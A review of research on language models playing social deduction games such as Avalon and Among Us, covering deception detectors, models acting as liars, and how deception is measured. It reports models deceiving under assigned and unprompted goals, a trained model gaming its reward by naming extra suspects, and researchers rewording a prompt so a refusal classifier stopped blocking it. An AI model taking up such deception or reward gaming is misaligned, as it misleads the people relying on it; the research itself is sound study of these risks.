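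GRAIL's votes give stronger evidence. The researchers treated each vote as a prediction of whether the proposed team contained an evil player, and scored the predictions with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of rejected teams that contained an evil player, and recall is the share of teams with an evil player that the agent rejected. GRAIL scored higher than both the human players (p = 0.007) and o4-mini (p = 0.01). People also rated its suggestions as more helpful than those of human players, but their ratings of how much each contributed to winning did not differ significantly.

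Human evil players were harder to identify than simulated ones. GRAIL's beliefs still separated good from evil by the end, but with less confidence, and the language model's adjustments to those beliefs made more difference than against other agents. Conversation therefore seems to matter more when the evil players are human. GRAIL often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively, and when several copies played on one team, they tended to repeat each other.

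GRAIL isn't equipped to play Merlin, because it has no second-order beliefs.

### AVCORP: training a detector on written games

Another approach is to train the language model itself to detect deception. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 250 five-player games for this purpose in *AVCORP*, again without Merlin or the Assassin. A program dealt the roles, fixed which missions would fail, and filled in teams and votes to match. Language models then wrote the discussion after each mission. Each speaker had one of 37 assigned tactics, such as sharing evidence (for good players) or cherry-picking it (for evil ones), and a skill level that set how subtly to use the tactic.

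One good player in each game is the Investigator, who speaks last. GPT-5.4 wrote this player's private reasoning without access to the true roles. For each of the other four players, the reasoning gives arguments that the player is good and that they are evil, a level of suspicion, and what the player probably believes. For strong suspects, it also covers what they want the Investigator to think. Each round ends with a remark to the group and a list of suspects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between two versions of the reasoning, using the true roles to break ties.

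In 233 games, the chosen versions, which serve as model answers, name both evil players and nobody else by the end. Mission results alone are enough to identify the evil players in only 12, so most of the information must come from the dialogue. But the models that wrote the dialogue were given each speaker's role in the prompt. The clues may be ones that a language model writes into a liar's lines, and these may differ from the clues that real liars give away.

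Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 225 of the games. They first trained it to imitate example answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generated 16 answers to each prompt and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The model could earn the maximum for some of the original rewards without finding the evil players, and one version trained on those rewards named about three suspects per round in a game with two evil players. The revised rewards gave credit for ranking evil players as more suspicious than good ones. The best version also learned to label each speaker's tactic.

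The researchers tested it on the remaining 25 games, counting a game as solved only if the final answer named both evil players and nobody else.

| Detector | Games solved, of 25 |
|---|---|
| Random pair (expected) | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B before training, under two prompts | 6 and 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
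| Model answers | 23 |

That is a large improvement for a small model, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is only two games. The researchers trained this version once. A version without the tactic labels, which they trained three times with the same revised rewards, averaged 16. The trained detectors had also seen 225 games from the same generator, while the larger models came to the format new. (Claude Opus 5.5 initially refused to continue in 16 games, because Anthropic's system classed the request as an attempt to extract its reasoning. The researchers reworded its prompt and ran all 25 again.)

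The training prompts were also flawed because they included the reference answers from the previous two rounds. Copying the more recent answer would solve 18 of the 25 test games. The detector also solved 18, but this is a coincidence, since in the test it saw only its own earlier reasoning. However, it may have learned to rely on answers that it would not have in play.

### From written games to human ones

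The 20 human games in Avalon-NLU are a harder test. Each has six players, and the good side includes Merlin and Percival, who have reason to hide their roles. The detector's training games had no good players like this. It judges from the position of a loyal servant and has to identify the two evil players among the other five.

| Detector | Games solved, of 20 | Precision, all rounds | Recall, all rounds | F1, all rounds |
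|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning prompt | 8 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Untrained, reasoning and tactics prompt | 4 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Best trained version | 7 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Naming all five players every time | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Precision is the share of named suspects who were evil, and recall is the share of evil players named. Saad and colleagues stress that every trained detector had a higher F1 across rounds than the untrained model, but most of that gain comes from naming more suspects. A high F1 can mean little here, because accusing everyone (last row) scores almost as well as the best trained version. The detector does better than chance, as 53% of its suspects were evil, compared with 40% for random accusations. However, one untrained version was right more often when it named someone.

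Training did not reliably improve the final answer either. The best trained version solved three more games than the untrained model with the same prompt, but one fewer than the untrained model with the simpler prompt. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers added guidance on weighing evidence and a fuller game record, the average number of games solved by their eight detectors after reinforcement learning rose from 3.4 to 6.6.

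### Choosing a measure

These results would look better or worse under a different measure, because each one answers a different question.

| Measure | Question it answers | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Does this team beat these opponents? | Weak opponents, strong teammates and luck |
| Vote accuracy | Does the agent support the right teams? | How many of the proposed teams contain an evil player |
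| Exact identification | Does the agent know the whole evil pair? | Late missions that settle the answer by logic, and no credit for finding one of the two |
| Beliefs reported during play | What does the agent infer, and how early? | Agents that don't act on the beliefs they report |

Vote accuracy needs a baseline, just as the detector's F1 does. If leaders chose three-player teams at random in a six-player game, four in five teams would contain an evil player. An agent that rejected every team would then have an F1 of 0.89 without inferring any player's allegiance.

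Win rate is the broadest measure, since an agent has to infer, persuade and vote well to win, but because it combines these skills, it can't show which of them the agent did well. Mirakhor (2026) scores detection, deception and influence separately across more than 8,700 games in AmongUs-X, a benchmark built on the video game Among Us. Agents report their beliefs at fixed points during meetings.

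### Knowing the game and modelling the players

An agent can identify the evil players without modelling anyone's mind. GRAIL does much of this with a graph that uses voting records. Mittal (2026) argues in *Triadic Werewolf* that two-sided games allow such shortcuts because every suspicious cue points to the same hidden side. A model that recognises how guilty people talk can therefore score well without considering what its opponents want. Mittal adds a Jester to Werewolf. In the usual version of that role, the player wins by getting voted out, so suspicious behaviour may come from the Jester rather than a werewolf.

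The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related gap between stating what another player will do and acting on it. A model might correctly predict that its opponent will play rock, then play scissors anyway. Similarly, an Avalon agent might name a player as evil, then approve a team that includes that player. Measuring exact identification would not reveal this error, but measuring vote accuracy would.

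*InMind* uses four tasks to test whether a model can recognise an individual player's style of reasoning and apply it as the game changes. Two sensible players can read the same votes differently, so knowing the rules isn't enough. The dataset has 30 full games played by people, with notes on a player's strategy in each round and reflections after the game. Some notes come from players and others from observers. Among the 11 models tested, even GPT-4o often relied on surface wording and had trouble linking its reflections to when events happened in the game. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result describes an older generation of models.

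In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three social games, combining imitation with rewards based on each game's outcome. Its win rate against the much larger Gemma-3-27B rose from 33% to 81% on those games, and from 39% to 54% on three others it had not trained on. Better prompting added only about six percentage points. The smaller gain on unfamiliar games suggests that much, but not all, of what the model learned was specific to the games it had practised.

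## Language models that play the deceivers

Both the evil players and Merlin have to mislead others. Saad and colleagues define deception as deliberately leading someone to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, to advance the deceiver's goal. An evil player who claims to be a loyal servant fits this definition, and so does a Merlin who pretends not to know who is evil. Because all talk is public, Merlin has to mislead the loyal servants along with the Assassin while trying to help them.

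To measure how well evil players deceive, researchers count how often they pass early missions, how often others put them on teams, and how often evil wins. For Merlin, they count the Assassin's correct guesses. All of these counts depend on more than skill at deception. An evil player can pass an early mission only if a leader picks that player for it. A correct guess may come from a careless Merlin, a perceptive Assassin or luck, and when one model plays both roles, researchers can't use the count to tell the first two apart. Chuchro's classifier, which found Merlin about as often as people did, avoided this problem because it guessed from recorded human games and so couldn't affect how well Merlin hid.

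### Early agents

In *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 agents a memory, a planning step and strategy notes that the agents revised after each game. In six-player games against agents adapted from a Werewolf program, the GPT-3.5 agents won nine of ten games as good and all ten as evil. As evil, they won by sabotaging openly. They played fail 84% of the time, compared with 37% for the evil agents adapted from the Werewolf program, and their opponents did not take advantage of this openness.

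Lan and colleagues measured persuasion by how often agents proposed themselves for a team and how often they got on it, and their agents beat the baseline on both measures. They assessed camouflage by what agents said about their roles in the first round. Morgana claimed a false identity in 10% of games and the Assassin in 15%. Lan and colleagues call this spontaneous, but the prompt they print for Morgana includes the instruction to "always pretend to be a loyal servant". Their Merlin, by contrast, gave away too much in the first round.

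*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) improved moves and talk separately. For moves, a language model wrote a short program that estimated each player's chance of winning from the state of the game, and Monte Carlo tree search used these estimates to look ahead. For talk, the model wrote a worksheet of questions for the agent to answer before speaking, such as how to cast doubt on a suspect without a direct accusation. The model then revised the program and the worksheet based on self-play games, trying new ideas but favouring those that had already helped.

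Strategist won 61% of its games against ReCon. It also won more often than a version of DeepRole (44% to 33%), but Light and colleagues had trained that version on only 160 games, so the result is weak evidence about the original.

Ten people then played 30 six-player games, each with one person and five Strategist agents. The people won 36.7% of the time and the agents 33.3%, a gap well within the margin of error. Strategist scored higher than the people for concealment but lower for reasoning and cooperation. However, the participants rated the agents while an experimenter rated the participants, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

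The voting records are better evidence of concealment. Strategist's votes varied less by role than people's did. As Merlin, it also voted more randomly than people did, which hides Merlin but helps the good side less.

### Repeated games among copies of GPT-5.1

For *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, published in April 2026, Suveen Ellawela ran 188 games in which every player was a copy of GPT-5.1. In most of them, agents remembered earlier games. The program revealed everyone's role after each game, and each agent wrote a short assessment of its own play and a note on every other player. Before the next game, each agent received its last three assessments and all its notes on the others.

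Ellawela also varied how long the model reasoned before each decision and counted the five-player games in which evil players passed early missions to build trust.

| Reasoning effort | Average thinking time | Games with early passes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5 seconds | 0 of 6 |
| Medium | 37.5 seconds | 5 of 6 |
| High | 107 seconds | 4 of 6 |
| Low, other games | 7.5 seconds | 27 of 76 |

The paper's headline comparison is 75% against 36%. The 75% combines the medium and high rows (9 of 12), and the 36% is the bottom row (27 of 76), not the 0 of 6 from the same experiment as the 75%. Ellawela describes the 76 as separate games, but the rest of the study has only 70 five-player games at low effort, so the 76 probably include the six in the top row. Without those six, the figure would be 27 of 70, or 39%.

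The larger comparison group makes the claim more cautious, but a difference remains between 9 of 12 and 27 of 76. If effort had no effect, a gap this large would occur about one time in 80. That calculation treats the games as independent, but these agents had memories, so a habit picked up in one game could carry over into the next. There is also no sign that high effort produced more early passes than medium effort.

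More reasoning therefore probably led to more patient sabotage. This is sound play, since Carminati and colleagues proved that evil loses nothing by letting both two-person missions succeed. It also follows the instructions in the evil players' prompts, which were to choose success or fail "strategically" and to "deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy". Ellawela doesn't report whether the patient teams won more often.

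The Assassin's accuracy also rose with effort, from 67% to 75% to 100%, but each figure is based on three or four guesses. In ten other five-player games at low effort, the Assassin was right in one guess out of five, worse than the one in three expected from chance.

Memory may have helped the good side. In matched sets of 60 games with five to ten players, evil won 40 games with memory and 48 without, a difference that chance could explain.

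### Reputation and luck in the deal

In the longest series, the same five agents played 50 games. After game 20, Ellawela ranked them by how often the other agents' notes had described them with words like "trustworthy" or "reliable". Over the remaining games, the top two, Alice and Diana, received 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 received by the bottom two, Bob and Eve. The difference is 38% if leaders' choices of themselves don't count.

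The five agents were the same model with the same instructions, so Alice was not inherently more honest than Eve. Their reputations had to come from what happened in the games, and the roles they drew were a large part of that. The notes on Alice, Bob and Eve use "straightforward" 71 times for games in which the player was good and twice for games in which the player was evil. An agent that drew good roles early would therefore receive more praise. Over 20 games, a player is evil eight times on average, but six or ten times would not be unusual.

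Alice may have been lucky in this way. In the notes on games they played as evil, the word "subtle" is used 16 times each for Bob and Eve but only three times for Alice, and the simplest explanation is that Alice was rarely evil.

Luck in the first 20 games could still produce a real reputation effect, in which favourable notes get an agent picked for more teams even though they reflect only the roles it was dealt. The agents did use their memories: Ellawela found 105 remarks that cited past games. Luck in the later games would be a bigger problem for the claim. If Alice and Diana also drew more good roles after game 20, Merlin would have steered teams towards them whatever their reputations. Ellawela doesn't adjust for this. The names could matter too, if the model tends to pick whoever comes first in a list. By game 3, with only two past games as evidence, Bob was already recommending Alice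 and Diana for the first mission.

Ellawela also concludes that agents learn to recognise how each player behaves in each role. But the agents wrote their notes after the program had revealed everyone's roles, so a note calling Bob "subtle" doesn't show that anyone could tell he was evil during the game.

Some agents saw the danger of relying on reputation. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role this time.

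### People facing AI saboteurs

*Secret Robot* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, tested whether AI agents could fool people, which games among copies of one model can't show. People played Avalon on a purpose-built website, and the study randomly assigned games to three conditions that differed in how many evil players were AI agents. Evil teams with AI members did far worse than all-human ones, and teams that paired a person with an AI agent did worst.

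Poor coordination might explain why the mixed pairs struggled. Evil partners cannot privately agree on which of them will sabotage a mission. If both play fail cards, they reveal more to the good side than necessary.

The results from GRAIL support the same conclusion. GRAIL was worse at identifying evil players when they were humans than when they were 2025 language models, even though it was trained on human games. Both findings suggest that people were better at hiding an evil role, which contradicts the ratings for Strategist. Neither finding covers models released since April 2026.

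### Ability and inclination

In all these experiments, the rules gave evil players a reason to deceive, and the prompts often told them to. Lying well as the Assassin is therefore evidence that a model can lie, but not that it is inclined to lie to a user who asks for help with an ordinary task. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in terms of the "magic circle", a term from game studies for a space in which players suspend ordinary social rules. The paper adds that well-known games have strategy guides online, so a model may be repeating tactics from its training data.

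Weak play is similarly ambiguous, because a model that plays the Assassin badly might lack the skill, or its training might have made it reluctant to lie.

Games are useful for studying deception because they make lies easy to check. The program records every player's role, so when an evil player claims to be good, researchers can see that the claim is false and that the speaker knows it. Outside a game, it is often hard to tell what a model believed when it made a false statement. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, argue that such games also let deception arise without planted backdoors or an instruction to deceive. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the role still gives the model a motive.

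### Letting the model choose its side

Olson and colleagues designed LieCraft to directly measure how inclined models are to deceive. At the start of each mission, five players secretly choose whether to be cooperators, who try to complete it, or defectors, who secretly sabotage it. The game has the same rules under ten themes, including a fantasy quest, an insurance company and a police force. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games. The table shows the share of missions in which each of five models chose to cooperate.

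| Model | Fantasy | Policing | Insurance | All ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 86% | 99% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 87% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 12% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 22% | 23% | 20% |

Defection rates clearly differ between models and between themes. Claude defected in about a quarter of fantasy missions but almost never in the realistic settings, as the idea of the magic circle would predict. Gemma showed the reverse pattern in the policing theme, so game-like framing can't fully explain the differences. Because the rates vary so much, a single cooperation rate is a poor guide to how a model would behave in a new setting.

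Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically. But LieCraft is a game with points, and its designers set the rewards so that defectors score more on average, to compensate for the risk of getting caught. Gemini may have defected often because it understood the scoring. The theme about a criminal gang is also reversed, so the defector there works with the police.

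LieCraft shows that models more inclined to defect are not necessarily better at it. Claude chose to defect least often but was the most successful defector, winning almost half the time. It may also have chosen favorable moments, since it defected in only about one mission in 20. The researchers then tested open models altered to stop refusing requests. The altered versions of Gemma and DeepSeek defected much more often, but altered models were worse at winning.

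In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation, with prompts that never mentioned deception or strategy. Agents with competing goals still deceived in 22% of their messages. This is closer to evidence of an inclination to deceive than anything from Avalon, where deception is part of the game. But agents whose goals were fully aligned had a higher rate, 29%. They would seem to have the least to gain from misleading each other, so the count may include messages that leave something out for harmless reasons.

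### Winning without deceiving

The other part of the objection is that evil can win without fooling anyone, for example when the Assassin identifies Merlin by a lucky guess. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso proposed a "Deception Elo" to measure how well models deceive, but Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, so they have the same weakness.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how much this matters using AmongUs-X. In Among Us, impostors secretly kill crewmates, and the survivors hold meetings to discuss whom to vote out. Mirakhor asked each crewmate before and after every meeting how likely each player was to be an impostor. An impostor's deception score is then

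ΔS = average over crewmates of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

If average suspicion of an impostor rises from 0.30 to 0.40 during a meeting, the score is −0.10.

All 21 models had negative average scores when playing against copies of themselves, from −0.167 to −0.005. Impostors nevertheless won 26% of these games, and 54% of those with two impostors among six players. In games between different models, an impostor's rating correlated only weakly with its deception score (r = 0.22, with a confidence interval that includes zero). It correlated more strongly with a measure combining kills and survival (r = 0.47). Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing efficiently and staying alive, and that ratings based on wins can't measure deception.

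The conclusion about ratings is well supported. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) found something similar in 1,100 games of Among Us, where impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. They equivocated more under pressure, but it rarely helped them win.

The claim that no model deceived anyone is weaker because AmongUs-X checks what players say against the record of where they were, and inserts "LIE DETECTED" into listeners' prompts when a claim is false. Few liars would do well under those conditions. AmongUs-X also offers impostors a menu of ready-made lies, so the scores partly reflect how good those lies are.

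The other reason is that suspicion of an impostor should rise during a meeting anyway, as crewmates compare what they saw. If suspicion would have risen by 0.20 had the impostor stayed silent, and lying held the increase to 0.05, the deception worked but would still score −0.05. Measuring the effect of the lie would require replaying the same meeting with the impostor silent.
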